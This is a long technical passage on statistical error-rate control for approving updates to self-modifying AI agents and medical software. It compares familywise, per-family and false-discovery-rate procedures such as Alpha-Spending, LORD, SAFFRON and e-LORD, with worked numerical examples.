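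A correction for many tests doesn't always require knowing their number in advance, as ZayxShawn claims it does. Dividing the error budget into equal shares does require it, but the levels can instead shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite over infinitely many tests. Statisticians call this method *Alpha-Spending*. Tian and Ramdas describe it as the online form of dividing a budget, and it works regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

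The 2025 version of the Statistical Gödel Machine sets the level of the kth test proportional to 1/k. Because the sum of 1/k grows without limit, this schedule requires a fixed maximum number of tests. Sengupta replaces it with levels proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)), and notes that an obvious choice of scaling constant would make the levels add up to 1.69 times the error budget, breaking the guarantee without any visible sign. For a 5 percent budget, the levels compare as follows.

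| Test | Equal shares, at most 100 tests | Proportional to 1/k, at most 100 tests | Sengupta's schedule, no maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.96% | 3.07% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.096% | 0.026% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.0096% | 0.0007% |
| 101 | nothing left | nothing left | 0.0007% |

Wu and colleagues conserve the error budget by using it only for full confirmation tests, which they run on candidates that pass a preliminary screening. Each confirmation test uses up its assigned level even if the candidate fails. In 2025 they presented this as a gain in power, but in the revision they say it has no universal advantage over other valid schedules.

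Other methods are designed to recover budget that Alpha-Spending wastes. *Online Fallback* passes the level of an approved candidate on to later tests. If the approval was correct, the test could not have produced an unsafe approval, so its level can be reused. If the approval was wrong, the familywise error has already happened, and further errors do not raise the FWER. Online Fallback is valid under any dependence, but Tian and Ramdas found that it adds almost no power unless the safe candidates cluster at the start.

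*ADDIS-Spending* is much more powerful. It uses the p-values to identify candidates that are probably safe, or so bad that they had almost no chance of passing, and avoids spending budget on them. But it assumes that the p-values are independent, or that only tests close together in time depend on one another. That assumption is hard to defend for a policy loop, where a candidate can depend on every earlier approval.

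Reused test data need a different correction. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) considers a developer who learns only whether each modification passed. There is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates, depending on the first result, and four possible third ones. Over ten tests, there are 1,023 possible candidates. Dividing the error budget among all of them controls the FWER even when every test uses the same data, but if the budget is 5 percent, each candidate is tested at a level of about 0.005 percent. The paper's procedures recover part of this loss by passing on the levels of approved modifications, and part by using the fact that successive versions of a model tend to make similar errors.

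### How far persistence supports the FWER

In 2025, Wu and colleagues argued that FDR methods suit temporary hypotheses, whose errors end with the test, whereas an approved self-modification permanently changes the system. In the revision, they conceded that operators can reverse many updates, and they treated the FWER and the FDR as objectives for different purposes.

The concession weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because reversing an update requires somebody to notice that it was bad. Cai and colleagues describe a system called MOSS that can restore the previous version when an updated agent fails its health checks. Such checks will catch a crash more readily than a one-percentage-point drop in quality, and a good approval test is also most likely to miss small drops. A rollback also cannot undo a wrong dose, and it leaves behind the data that the unsafe policy collected.

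How long an error lasts also depends on what an approval does. If approvals add edits to a system, such as new tools or instructions for an agent, a bad edit can survive many later approvals. A bad policy is removed at the next approval if each approval replaces the whole policy, and with a fixed floor, the next safe approval restores the required performance. In that case, strict testing delays the replacement of an unsafe policy, a drawback missing from the persistence argument.

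Even where errors persist, this mainly shows that each one does a lot of harm. That is a good reason to prefer the FWER to the FDR, since safe approvals elsewhere do not repair a lasting fault. But a limit on the expected number of unsafe approvals also counts every lasting fault. The FWER is preferable to that limit only if the first error does most of the damage, for example by corrupting the tests or causing an accident that ends the program.

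### One error and ten errors count the same

The FWER is the probability of at least one error, so errors after the first do not affect a familywise guarantee, and a procedure can be designed to exploit this.

Online Fallback does so in the following example. An operator plans 100 tests with a 5 percent budget and gives each an equal share of 0.05 percent. In the simplest version of the method, each approval adds that test's entire level to the next test's level. The first 60 candidates are safe and all pass, so test 61 runs at 61 × 0.05 = 3.05 percent. The other 40 candidates are unsafe, and their tests share so much data that they all have the same p-value. With probability 3.05 percent, candidate 61 passes, its level is added to the next test's, and the other 39 pass too. The FWER is therefore 3.05 percent, which is within the budget, but the expected number of unsafe approvals is 40 ×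 0.0305 = 1.22. Under Alpha-Spending, which does not carry levels forward, the expected number would be 0.02.

The best reply is to use a procedure that does not recycle its error budget. The proof of the Statistical Gödel Machine theorem can start at any test. Given everything so far, including any errors, the probability of another unsafe approval is at most the remaining budget. Wu and colleagues use a level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)) for the kth test in their simulations, which leaves a budget of 0.5 percent after nine tests. An operator who has already made a mistake therefore still has a guarantee, provided that the mistake has not invalidated the later tests.

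This protection comes from dividing the budget, not from the definition of the FWER. An operator who relies on it is in effect asking for the stricter guarantee, a limit on the expected number of unsafe approvals.

### Two later frameworks for self-modifying agents

The revision of the Statistical Gödel Machine compares it with two 2026 frameworks for agents that edit their own harness. One is Sengupta's SEA architecture, which builds directly on the Statistical Gödel Machine and aims to control the FWER because, in Sengupta's words, an accepted edit is "an irreversible commit". The same doubt applies to this reason as before, especially since SEA records every version of the harness, so it should be possible to restore an old one.

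SEA runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and computes a lower confidence bound on the gain. It then subtracts a penalty for how far the edit shifts the distribution of rewards, since an edited agent also changes the conditions under which it operates. It approves the edit if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance. An approved edit may therefore be slightly worse than the incumbent, so the corollary about steady improvement does not apply and bio-creep is possible.

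Sengupta does not claim to have proved the design safe. The statistical components have published proofs, but it is an open question whether familywise control still holds when the agent proposes its own edits and changes its own data. The penalty also depends on knowing how strongly edits shift the data. SEA's results on software-repair tasks do not resolve this question, because Sengupta left this gate out of the live system to save time.

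The other framework, from Cai and colleagues, is called Safe Harness in the revision. Its approval rule has two gates. The candidate must improve sufficiently on tasks the current agent fails, and its performance on tasks the agent already handles must not change much. The rule then uses the two thresholds to compute a minimum overall gain, counting the whole permitted change on the second group as a loss and allowing for estimation error. It approves the candidate only if this minimum is positive.

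For example, suppose the agent fails 40 percent of its tasks. The rule requires a contribution of 0.10 to overall performance from those tasks, and permits an average change of 0.05 on the rest. Without estimation error, the minimum gain would be 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. If the first estimate could be off by 0.02, the second by 0.01 and the failure rate by 0.02, it falls to

0.10 − 0.02 − (0.6 + 0.02) × (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 0.043.

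An approved update counts as an error in this framework if its true gain is below its certified minimum, even if it improves the agent. Cai and colleagues bound the probability of such an error at each step and require the bounds to add up to no more than a budget for the run. They use this form of familywise control because it lets the operator add up the gains. With probability at least one minus the budget, every certified minimum is correct, so the final agent is better than the first by at least their sum. Three updates like the one in the example would guarantee a total gain of about 0.13.

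A guarantee on the unsafe share could not support that sum, because a single bad update might cancel the gains from all the others. The argument holds even if updates are reversible, because an operator who can undo any change still needs all the minimums to be correct at once to state how much the system has improved.

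## The case for bounding the expected number of unsafe approvals

A hospital group that uses self-updating software from several suppliers may accept an occasional unsafe update, but want no more than about two in a decade. It can state this tolerance as a limit on the expected number of unsafe approvals, which statisticians call the *per-family error rate*. A limit on the familywise error rate (FWER) cannot express it, because the FWER counts ten errors the same as one.

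### Error budgets that add up

If each system makes at most 0.02 unsafe approvals a year on average, then ten systems together average at most 0.2 a year, or 2 in a decade. This is true even if all the suppliers train on similar data and tend to make the same mistakes, because expected values add even when errors are correlated.

The hospital group can also run the calculation in reverse, dividing two errors a decade into 0.2 a year, and then into 0.02 a year for each of its ten systems. Each supplier can then set its own test levels without knowing how the others are doing. For example, a supplier that tests a candidate every week can divide its 0.02 into 52 test levels of about 0.04 percent.

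Probabilities are harder to combine because the result depends on how the errors are related. If each system has a 2 percent chance of at least one unsafe approval in any year, the chance of at least one across ten systems and ten years could be anywhere from 2 to 100 percent.

The expected number also suits harms that accumulate. If every unsafe approval does about the same amount of harm, the expected total harm is about that amount times the expected number. If the harms differ, the operator can weight each test by the harm an unsafe approval would do. Suppose an unsafe update would reach 1,000 patients in one system and 100,000 in another. A test at the 0.1 percent level exposes at most 1 patient on average in the first system and 100 in the second, and the operator can limit the sum of these averages instead of the expected number of unsafe approvals.

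### The debate over the per-family error rate

Spjotvoll (1972), in *On the Optimality of Some Multiple Comparison Procedures*, gave an early mathematical reason for working with the expected number. He limited the expected number of false rejections when every hypothesis is true, then looked for the most powerful tests within that limit. For common problems of comparing group averages, these were ordinary t-tests, each at a reduced level. Dividing the error budget among separate tests therefore gives the most power in those problems.

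Spjotvoll's limit on the expected number of false rejections covers only the case where every hypothesis is true. Separate tests at fixed levels that add up to the limit also stay within it when some hypotheses are false, because only the levels of the true hypotheses count toward the expected number.

Statisticians long thought the choice between the two rates hardly mattered. *Are Per-Family Type I Error Rates Relevant in Social and Behavioral Science?* (Frane, 2015) quotes a 1966 textbook by Rupert Miller that calls the choice "essentially a matter of taste".

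The choice began to matter when statisticians devised methods that gain power by adjusting the level of each test to the results of the others. Hochberg's procedure, for example, rejects every hypothesis if the largest p-value is at or below 5 percent. Suppose a study measures ten outcomes so closely related that their p-values are always equal, and the treatment affects none of them. In 5 percent of such studies, all ten p-values are at or below 5 percent and the researcher makes ten errors, so the FWER is 5 percent but the expected number of errors is 0.5.

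Frane found a smaller gap under more ordinary conditions. He simulated 100,000 studies per setting, each comparing two groups of 50 people with no real differences between them. With five outcomes and a correlation of 0.6, a similar method called Hommel's procedure kept the FWER below 0.05 but produced about 0.067 errors per study. Equal division kept both rates within 0.05 at every correlation. A deployment loop cannot use Hochberg's or Hommel's procedure, because both need all the p-values at once. But Online Fallback can raise the expected number of errors in the same way, as the example in the previous section showed.

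Frane argues that the expected number of errors is the right quantity to limit when "every mistake hurts". If a therapy appears to relieve several symptoms, for example, many false findings are worse than one. He also defends equal division, which is often considered too cautious. It is too cautious for a researcher who wants to control only the FWER, since other methods do so with more power. But those methods do not limit the expected number of errors, so a researcher who wants that limit cannot use them instead.

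Troendle, Martin and Berger (2015), in *Per Family Error Rates*, reply that additional errors do not always do additional harm. Suppose a trial measures several outcomes, and doctors will recommend the treatment if any one of them improves. One false finding is enough to produce the wrong recommendation, and a second does not change it. Controlling the FWER is then sufficient, and limiting the expected number of false findings reduces power without any benefit.

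Troendle and colleagues limit this argument to trials of that kind and accept that the expected number may suit other situations. Repeated policy updates are one such situation, because each approval is a separate decision that puts another policy into use. Their argument does apply when several tests inform a single decision, such as when one candidate is compared with each earlier version.

They also say that the error level should depend on the harm an error would do. Wrongly concluding that broccoli prevents arthritis would lead people to eat more broccoli, so a trial could use a level well above 5 percent. A trial of a toxic cancer drug calls for 5 percent or perhaps 1 percent. An operator can likewise choose the tolerable number of unsafe approvals based on the harm an unsafe approval would do.

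Keselman (2015), in *Per Family or Familywise Type I Error Control*, objects that controlling either rate reduces power too much. Frane suggests collecting more data or improving the measurements, but researchers in Keselman's department share a limited pool of subjects, and a medical manufacturer may likewise have to wait for patients. One of the two alternatives Keselman recommends is the false discovery rate (FDR), which Benjamini and Hochberg presented as combining Spjotvoll's concern about the number of errors with concern about how likely a given rejection is to be false.

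The other is the *k-FWER*, the probability of making k or more errors. It suits an operator who wants to be fairly sure of making at most two errors in a decade, rather than two on average. An expected number of 2 leaves a 32 percent chance of three or more if the errors are independent and each test has a small level. Cutting the budget to 0.15 keeps that chance at or below 5 percent under any dependence, because Markov's inequality bounds it by 0.15/3. But Keselman acknowledges that the k-FWER, like the FWER, ignores any errors beyond its threshold, so with k set to 3, thirty errors count the same as three.

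Gordon and colleagues had already disputed the claim that FDR methods are inherently more powerful. On simulated gene data, they compared equal division with Benjamini and Hochberg's FDR procedure, after adjusting both so that about 4 percent of rejections were false on average. The two had the same average power, but equal division gave steadier results. With correlated genes, the two procedures rejected the same number of hypotheses in 331 of 500 trials. Equal division rejected more in 145 trials, and the FDR procedure rejected more in only 24, but often by a much larger margin.

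In this comparison, an FDR procedure's usual advantage in power came from allowing more errors, and equal division had the same power when given a larger budget. But setting that budget required knowing which genes really differed. An operator who does not know which candidates are safe cannot work out what budget corresponds to a 4 percent share of unsafe approvals.

### The Bad Approval Count

Feng and colleagues use the expected number of bad approvals in a procedure for approving updates to a manufacturer's diagnostic software. Their *Bad Approval Count* is this expected number over a moving window of the last W time points, with each approval judged, as before, against every earlier approved version. The manufacturer and the regulator choose the window's length and the error budget in advance.

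The manufacturer may propose any update, including a harmful one, so the procedure has to work for every possible proposal. Feng and colleagues note that companies have sometimes changed products without improving them, to extend a patent, sell a supposedly new version or make it hard for competitors to compare.

1. At each time point, such as the end of a month, the manufacturer proposes a candidate and sets a deadline for its approval.
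2. The procedure gives the candidate a test level and charges that level to the error budget.
3. It lists the versions to compare the candidate with. These are all the versions approved so far and any pending candidates that might win approval in the meantime.
4. As new patient data arrive, it compares the candidate with these versions in order, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison the candidate fails. The candidate may try again at the next time point until its deadline. Repeated attempts would raise the error rate, so the procedure divides the candidate's level among them.
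5. It approves the candidate once it has passed against every version approved by then. If several candidates pass at the same time, the newest one takes over.
6. When the candidate's deadline drops out of the window, the procedure returns the charge to the budget, whether or not the candidate passed.

The pending candidates in step 3 matter because tests overlap. Suppose the manufacturer proposes candidate A in January and candidate B in February, when only the original version is approved. If A passes in March, B must be acceptable compared with both A and the original. If the procedure had been set up to test B only against the original, it could not validly approve B.

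To see how the budget works, suppose it is 0.20, the window reaches back 12 months, and each candidate has two months to pass. If the manufacturer gives each test a level of 0.05, the first four monthly tests use up the whole budget. The first candidate's deadline is month 3, so its charge returns in month 16, when the window reaches back only to month 4. Each charge therefore stays in place for 15 months. A manufacturer that wants to propose a candidate every month can give each test a level of 0.20/15, or about 1.3 percent, and continue indefinitely. Under Alpha-Spending, the levels would have to shrink toward zero. (The printed formula starts each charge only at the deadline, but the guarantee requires it to start when the test does, which is how Feng and colleagues describe it in words.)

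The proof that the expected number of bad approvals in the window stays within the budget has three steps:

1. The ordered comparisons limit the probability of approving a bad candidate to its test level, as the first section explained.
2. The expected number of bad approvals in the window is the sum of these probabilities over all the candidates whose tests could have ended in approval within it.
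3. The levels of those candidates are all still charged to the budget, so their sum cannot exceed it.

The argument requires each test to be valid at its stated level, but the tests need not be independent. Feng and colleagues ensure validity by testing each candidate only on data collected after it was proposed. The argument also combines both sides of Frane's debate with Troendle and colleagues. All comparisons for one candidate inform a single approval decision, so controlling the probability of any error among them is enough. Different candidates lead to different approvals, so the procedure adds up their errors.

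If the window is infinite, used budget is never restored, and the procedure becomes a form of Alpha-Spending in which each candidate must be acceptable compared with every earlier version. The budget then limits the expected number of bad approvals over the system's lifetime, and therefore the FWER. A budget of 0.05 keeps the lifetime chance of any bad approval at or below 5 percent.

### What a finite window permits

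With a finite window, the budget becomes available again as old tests drop out. A limit of 0.2 expected errors per window allows 20 × 0.2 = 4 expected errors over 20 successive, non-overlapping windows. If each window covers a year, that is two a decade, the hospital group's original tolerance.

The lifetime probability of an error is much less reassuring. The table assumes that the windows are independent and that each has a 20 percent chance of containing one bad approval and otherwise contains none.

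| Successive windows | Expected bad approvals | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 89% |
| 20 | 4 | 99% |

A moving window is still stricter than a budget that resets every January. Under the yearly budget, a manufacturer could use 0.2 in December and another 0.2 in January, which allows 0.4 expected errors in two months. The moving window prevents this because every period of its length must stay within 0.2.

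Feng and colleagues accept a finite window because they consider an infinite one too strict in most cases. An infinite window uses up the error budget without ever renewing it, so the procedure has less and less power to approve good updates. A window of a single time point, however, allows errors to build up over the long run. Feng and colleagues expect the right length to lie between these extremes and leave the choice to manufacturers and regulators. They also point out a precedent for renewal in drug regulation, where each new clinical trial starts with a fresh error allowance.

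A renewed budget is not a lifetime guarantee, and a manufacturer can exploit the renewal. Suppose it proposes the same unsafe update once per window, on fresh data each time, and uses the whole 0.2 budget on that one test. The update then has up to a 99 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 windows, even though the procedure stays within its budget in every window.

The procedure limits the damage from a bad approval because it keeps comparing candidates with old versions after their charges have returned. A bad approval therefore does not lower the standard for later ones. Any correctly approved candidate must be within the non-inferiority margin of every earlier version on every measure, including the versions that came before the error. So the next correct approval brings performance back to within that margin, and a series of correct approvals cannot gradually lower performance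 by more than the margin.

The windowed guarantee limits the rate of bad approvals for as long as the system runs, but the total still grows with time. This is enough for an operator who can tolerate two errors a decade indefinitely, but not for one whose first error could end the program. A manufacturer that advertised "at most 0.2 expected errors" without mentioning the window would mislead its customers.

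### Expert review between automated stretches

Feng and colleagues concede that their procedures cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that full automation may be the wrong goal. Human experts could do a thorough analysis every couple of years, and the manufacturer could use the automatic procedure to deploy updates quickly in between.

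Suppose the experts review the software every two years, every review finds and removes any unsafe version, and the procedure has a budget of 0.2 expected unsafe approvals between reviews. Over 20 years, the budget allows 2 expected unsafe approvals. But on any given day, the chance that an unsafe approval has occurred since the last review is at most 20 percent, however long the software has been in use, and the reviews keep any unsafe version from staying in use for more than two years.

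The experts could also handle changes that the procedure cannot. The proof assumes that the patient population stays the same, which is hard to believe over 20 years. Feng and colleagues note that if an update is better than its predecessor one year and worse the next, it is difficult even to say whether approving it was an error.

Real reviews will miss some unsafe versions, especially where the decline is small, and Feng and colleagues do not bound how often reviews make errors. An operator who can estimate how often reviews fail can include those failures in the expected number of errors. If each of ten reviews has at most a 1 percent chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe version, together they add at most 0.1 to that number.

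## The case for bounding the share of approvals that are unsafe

A limit of two expected unsafe approvals a decade stays the same however many updates a system approves. It allows one in five approvals to be unsafe if there are ten, but only one in 500 if there are a thousand, and the tests must then be so strict that many good updates fail. An operator whose system improves often may prefer a limit that grows with the number of safe approvals, such as a false discovery rate (FDR) of 5 percent, which allows, on average, about one unsafe approval for every 19 safe ones.

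Feng and colleagues offer a limit on the share of approvals that are unsafe to manufacturers who want their software to improve on average and can tolerate an occasional drop in performance. For these manufacturers, a fixed limit on the number of unsafe approvals is stricter than necessary.

Suppose each safe approval raises performance by one unit and each unsafe approval lowers it by L units. If 5 percent of approvals are unsafe, 100 approvals bring 95 units of gain and 5L units of loss, so performance improves overall as long as L is below 19. L is well below 19 for a recommender system if an unsafe approval only means that it occasionally shows duller articles. The calculation doesn't apply if one unsafe approval can cause a loss that no number of improvements makes up for, such as a death.

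Strictly, the calculation needs a limit on the modified false discovery rate (mFDR), which is the expected number of unsafe approvals divided by the expected number of approvals. A system that approves nothing in 19 years out of 20 and ten unsafe policies in the other year has an FDR of 5 percent, even though every approval makes it worse. Fisher (2022), in *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON*, notes that the mFDR may fit more easily into decision theory, although others find the FDR easier to interpret.

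Fisher adds that the mFDR may suit error control by many separate parties, such as the hospital group's suppliers. If each supplier's expected unsafe approvals are at most 5 percent of its expected approvals, the same holds for the whole group, because both expected numbers sum across suppliers. (The usual correction to the denominator adds at most 0.05 to each supplier's expected number of unsafe approvals.) FDR limits do not combine this way. If two suppliers both have the record just described and their bad years never coincide, the group's FDR is 10 percent.

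### Alpha-investing

Foster and Stine introduced the first procedure with a growing allowance in 2008 and called it *alpha-investing*. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2019), in *SAFFRON*, summarize its rules, which treat the error budget as wealth:

1. Start with wealth equal to the target α, say 0.05.
2. Choose a level αₜ for the next test. The price of the test, αₜ/(1 − αₜ), must not exceed the current wealth.
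3. If the candidate fails, subtract the price.
4. If the candidate passes, add α.

An operator who tests the first candidate at the 1 percent level has wealth of 0.0399 if it fails and 0.10 if it passes. An approval adds wealth because a larger total number of approvals can include more unsafe ones without increasing the unsafe share.

Foster and Stine set each level to a fraction of the current wealth. Under this rule, an extra early approval can lower a later level. The proofs of FDR control require that this never happen, so the original method provably controls only the mFDR.

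### LORD, step by step

Javanmard and Montanari devised a procedure called LORD, for "significance Levels based On Recent Discovery". The version described below is LORD++, a 2017 improvement that most authors now call LORD.

LORD works by keeping an estimate of the unsafe share below the target. As with a divided budget, the levels used on unsafe candidates limit the expected number of unsafe approvals. The operator does not know which candidates those were, so LORD adds up all the levels and divides by the number of approvals so far, R:

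estimated unsafe share = (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₜ) / max(1, R).

The operator picks a starting budget w₀ of at most α and a decreasing list of fractions γ(1), γ(2), … that add up to 1. If the earlier approvals came at tests τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on, the next level is

αₜ = w₀γ(t) + (α − w₀)γ(t − τ₁) + αγ(t − τ₂) + αγ(t − τ₃) + …

The fractions spread the starting budget over all the tests and the reward for each approval over the tests that follow it. The reward is α for every approval except the first, which Robertson and colleagues explain has a reward of only α − w₀ because max(1, R) is 1 both before and after it.

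Fisher found a choice of fractions that makes the rule much simpler. If each fraction is smaller than the one before by a constant proportion, and the starting budget is the whole of α, then

αₜ = f × (α × max(1, Rₜ₋₁) − α₁ − … − αₜ₋₁),

where Rₜ₋₁ is the number of approvals before test t. At each test, the operator works out how much of the allowance remains and spends the fraction f of it. Here is a short stream with α = 5 percent and f = 0.1.

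| Test | Approvals so far | Allowance | Already spent | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0.50% | passes |
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 0.50% | 0.45% | fails |
| 3 | 1 | 5% | 0.95% | 0.41% | passes |
| 4 | 2 | 10% | 1.36% | 0.86% | fails |
| 5 | 2 | 10% | 2.22% | 0.78% | passes |
| 6 | 3 | 15% | 3.00% | 1.20% | passes |
| 7 | 4 | 20% | 4.20% | 1.58% | fails |
| 8 | 4 | 20% | 5.78% | 1.42% | – |

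After seven tests the levels add up to 5.78 percent, which would exceed a familywise budget of 5 percent. But with four approvals, the estimated unsafe share is only 1.4 percent.

Over a longer stream, the results matter far more than the starting level. The last column below shows the familywise schedule 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which does not depend on the results.

| Test | LORD, every candidate passes | LORD, no candidate passes | Familywise schedule |
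|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 2.50% |
| 3 | 0.91% | 0.41% | 0.42% |
| 10 | 3.04% | 0.19% | 0.045% |
| 20 | 4.32% | 0.068% | 0.012% |
| 50 | 4.97% | 0.0029% | 0.0020% |

With steady success, the LORD level climbs toward 5 percent and stays there. It can never exceed α, because the fractions add up to 1. Without any success, LORD ends up almost as strict as the familywise schedule.

Robertson and colleagues point out that an operator may also resubmit a failed candidate's old p-value once the significance level has risen, provided that the decision to resubmit depends only on the fact that the candidate failed and not on the p-value. Suppose an unsafe candidate failed at the 0.5 percent level and the operator tries again at 3 percent. Given that it failed the first test, its chance of passing the second is (0.03 − 0.005)/0.995, or about 2.5 percent. This is below 3 percent, so the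 second test still meets its stated level.

### SAFFRON: no charge for strong evidence

LORD charges for every test, although only unsafe candidates can produce unsafe approvals. If most candidates are safe, most of the charge is unnecessary. SAFFRON, the procedure of Ramdas and colleagues, uses the p-values to estimate how much of the budget went to unsafe candidates. The operator picks a cutoff λ, usually 0.5, and the estimate becomes

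estimated unsafe share = (sum of αᵢ/(1 − λ) over tests with a p-value above λ) / max(1, R).

With λ at 0.5, a test uses none of the error budget if its p-value is 0.5 or less, and twice its level otherwise. If an unsafe candidate's p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two cases are equally likely, so the test uses exactly its level on average. A safe candidate seldom has a p-value above 0.5. If it does so 2 percent of the time, the test uses 4 percent of its level on average.

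Fisher's simplified version is again a fraction of what remains:

αₜ = (1 − λ) × f × (α × max(1, Rₜ₋₁) − charges so far),

except that the level may never exceed λ. In the short stream above, let the candidates that fail tests 2 and 7 have p-values of 0.2, and let the one that fails test 4 have a p-value of 0.8. SAFFRON starts at 0.25 percent, half of LORD's level, and charges only for test 4. By test 8 its level is 0.95 percent, still below LORD's 1.42 percent. But if every candidate passes, SAFFRON never charges anything. Its level overtakes LORD's at test 18 and reaches 12.25 percent at test 50.

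Robertson and colleagues applied SAFFRON and LORD to seven treatment comparisons from STAMPEDE, a long-running prostate cancer trial. Only one of the seven p-values was above 0.5. SAFFRON accepted two treatments and would have tested an eighth comparison at the 1.65 percent level, while LORD accepted none and would have tested it at the 0.02 percent level.

### What the guarantees require

Both procedures keep the mFDR at or below α, at any test number fixed in advance, under three conditions:

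1. Given the information that the operator used to set its level, an unsafe candidate's p-value is at or below u with probability at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. Statisticians call such a p-value *conditionally valid*.
2. Each level depends only on that earlier information, and so does λ if it varies.
3. The estimated unsafe share never exceeds α.

The proof for LORD is that the expected number of unsafe approvals is at most the expected sum of the levels, and the third condition keeps that expected sum at or below α × E[max(1, R)].

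The standard theorem for the FDR adds two more conditions:

4. The p-values of unsafe candidates are independent of one another and of the p-values of safe candidates.
5. The levels are *monotone*, meaning that an extra approval never lowers a later level. In SAFFRON, moving an earlier p-value from above λ to below it must not lower a later level either.

These assumptions are needed because the FDR averages a ratio. An unsafe approval counts for more in a stream with few approvals, so the proof has to rule out that unsafe approvals tend to occur in such streams. Fisher shows that independence can be relaxed to a form of positive dependence, in which a low p-value for an unsafe candidate tends to accompany low p-values for other candidates. Conditional validity is still necessary.

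### Why a policy loop fails the independence condition

Robertson and colleagues arrange applications from easy to hard. Website experiments on separate groups of visitors are close to independent. Drug trials that share a control group have a known positive dependence. When many researchers test hypotheses on overlapping data from public databases, the tests can have any form of dependence. A policy loop that reuses test data most resembles this last case.

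Collecting fresh data for every test does not restore independence, because each approval affects the training data of later candidates and therefore their likely p-values. The dependence may also be in the opposite direction from the one Fisher's theorem requires, since an unsafe policy can produce poor data that makes later candidates fail. Unsafe approvals would then tend to occur in streams with few approvals, where they raise the FDR most.

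The mFDR guarantee avoids this problem because mFDR averages the numerator and the denominator separately. But the guarantee still needs conditional validity, and Fisher proves that a continuous p-value can be conditionally valid only if it is independent of the information that set its level, or if it is wasteful, meaning that a more powerful p-value would also have been valid. When an operator reuses test data and sets levels from the earlier results, the p-values usually meet neither condition.

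If tests in the same month share data but tests in different months do not, one remedy is to set each month's levels using only the results of earlier months. Dependence within a month then does not weaken the guarantee, but successes during the month cannot raise that month's levels.

Ignoring the conditions is riskier with SAFFRON than with LORD. Robertson and colleagues review simulations in which the tests had correlations of plus or minus 0.5. LORD stayed within its FDR limit, but SAFFRON exceeded the limit when few hypotheses were false, and the excess grew as the number of tests rose from 100 to 1,000.

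### What e-value procedures recover

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, replace the independence condition with more cautious accounting. Before test j, the operator knows that if the candidate passes, there will be at least Rⱼ₋₁ + 1 approvals in total, and later approvals can only increase that number. An unsafe approval at test j therefore adds at most 1/(Rⱼ₋₁ + 1) to the final unsafe share, however later results depend on it. So it is enough to keep the sum

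α₁/(R₀ + 1) + α₂/(R₁ + 1) + α₃/(R₂ + 1) + …

at or below α. Their procedure e-LORD spends a fraction ωₜ of what remains of α, multiplied by Rₜ₋₁ + 1, and approves the candidate if its e-value is at least 1/αₜ. It controls the FDR as long as each unsafe candidate's e-value has a mean of at most 1 given the past. A companion procedure, e-SAFFRON, also waives the charge for strong evidence.

The guarantee comes mostly from how the procedure accounts for its error budget. Zhang and colleagues prove the same result for conditionally valid p-values, so an operator who has those does not need e-values to drop the independence assumption. E-values are often easier to construct, since the only requirement is on their mean. An earlier procedure, e-LOND, allows any dependence between the e-values, but it spreads its budget by a schedule fixed in advance. Neither method's guarantee holds if the data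 used to test a candidate also helped to choose it, because the e-value can then have a mean above 1.

With this robustness, approvals no longer add to the budget. They only reduce how much of it a later test at a given level uses. If every candidate passes and the operator always uses 10 percent of the remaining budget, e-LORD's level rises from 0.5 percent to about 1.9 percent at test 10, then falls to 0.14 percent at test 50. The level at test 50 is about 70 times the familywise level, but LORD's would be 4.97 percent. Using a smaller fraction makes the budget last longer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest setting the fraction in inverse proportion to the number of tests planned.

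The e-values themselves also cost power. Kuang, Gang and Xia (2026), in *SCORE*, trace much of the loss to evidence beyond the threshold, which the earlier procedures ignore. At a level of 1 percent, a candidate needs an e-value of 100, and one with an e-value of 5,000 gets no further credit. Their method refunds the excess, up to the full charge for the test. If the level is αₜ and the e-value is e, the charge falls from αₜ to

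αₜ − (αₜe − 1), but never below zero.

At the 1 percent level, an e-value of 100.5 halves the charge and an e-value of 101 removes it. Nearly every approval then carries no charge, and the remaining charges come mainly from failures, much as in alpha-investing. Kuang and colleagues prove that the refund never lowers a level and still needs only conditional validity. The refund helps most when some safe candidates have very strong evidence and others fall just short, because refunds from the strong ones make the tests of the others easier. It helps little if safe candidates rarely reach the threshold, because there is then little to refund.

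### Controlling the share in a single stream

The procedures discussed so far control averages. *SupLORD*, which Xu and Ramdas published in 2022, controls the false discovery exceedance, the probability that the running share of unsafe approvals ever reaches a chosen value. Robertson and colleagues report that the only earlier online procedure for controlling this probability had no more power than Alpha-Spending.

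SupLORD gains power partly by letting the operator choose how many approvals must happen before the guarantee begins. If the limit is 10 percent and the guarantee begins at the thirtieth approval, two of the first thirty approvals can be unsafe without violating the guarantee. The operator gives up protection during the early approvals, which may be when it matters most for a new system.

SupLORD needs only conditionally valid p-values. It also controls the FDR at a time the operator chooses based on the results so far, such as after a run of good updates, whereas the usual guarantees for LORD and SAFFRON hold at fixed test numbers. Fisher shows that those two guarantees also hold when testing stops after a preset number of approvals. SupLORD's main practical drawback, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that it has several settings that strongly affect its performance and no established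 way to choose them.

### The number of errors can grow without limit

In the LORD stream where every candidate passes, the significance levels sum to 2.0 by test 50 and 49.5 by test 1,000, while under the familywise schedule their sum never exceeds 0.05. An FDR guarantee therefore permits dozens of unsafe approvals in a system that runs long enough, and the 950 good updates do not help a patient affected by an unsafe one.

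Like the persistence argument, this case depends largely on whether an approval replaces the whole policy or adds a lasting edit. If approvals replace the policy at a steady rate and 5 percent of them are unsafe, the system runs an unsafe policy about 5 percent of the time, however long it has been running. If approvals add lasting edits, 1,000 of them at the same unsafe share could leave about 50 unsafe edits active at once, and the FDR does not measure this growing hazard.

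The objection is also decisive for irreversible harms. Fifty fatal accidents are worse than two, however many updates were good. An operator can guard against this by setting both limits and testing each candidate at the lower of the two levels, which satisfies both guarantees. But if the second limit covers the system's whole life, the levels must eventually shrink as they do under a familywise schedule.

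### Easy approvals can pay for a lax test of a dangerous candidate

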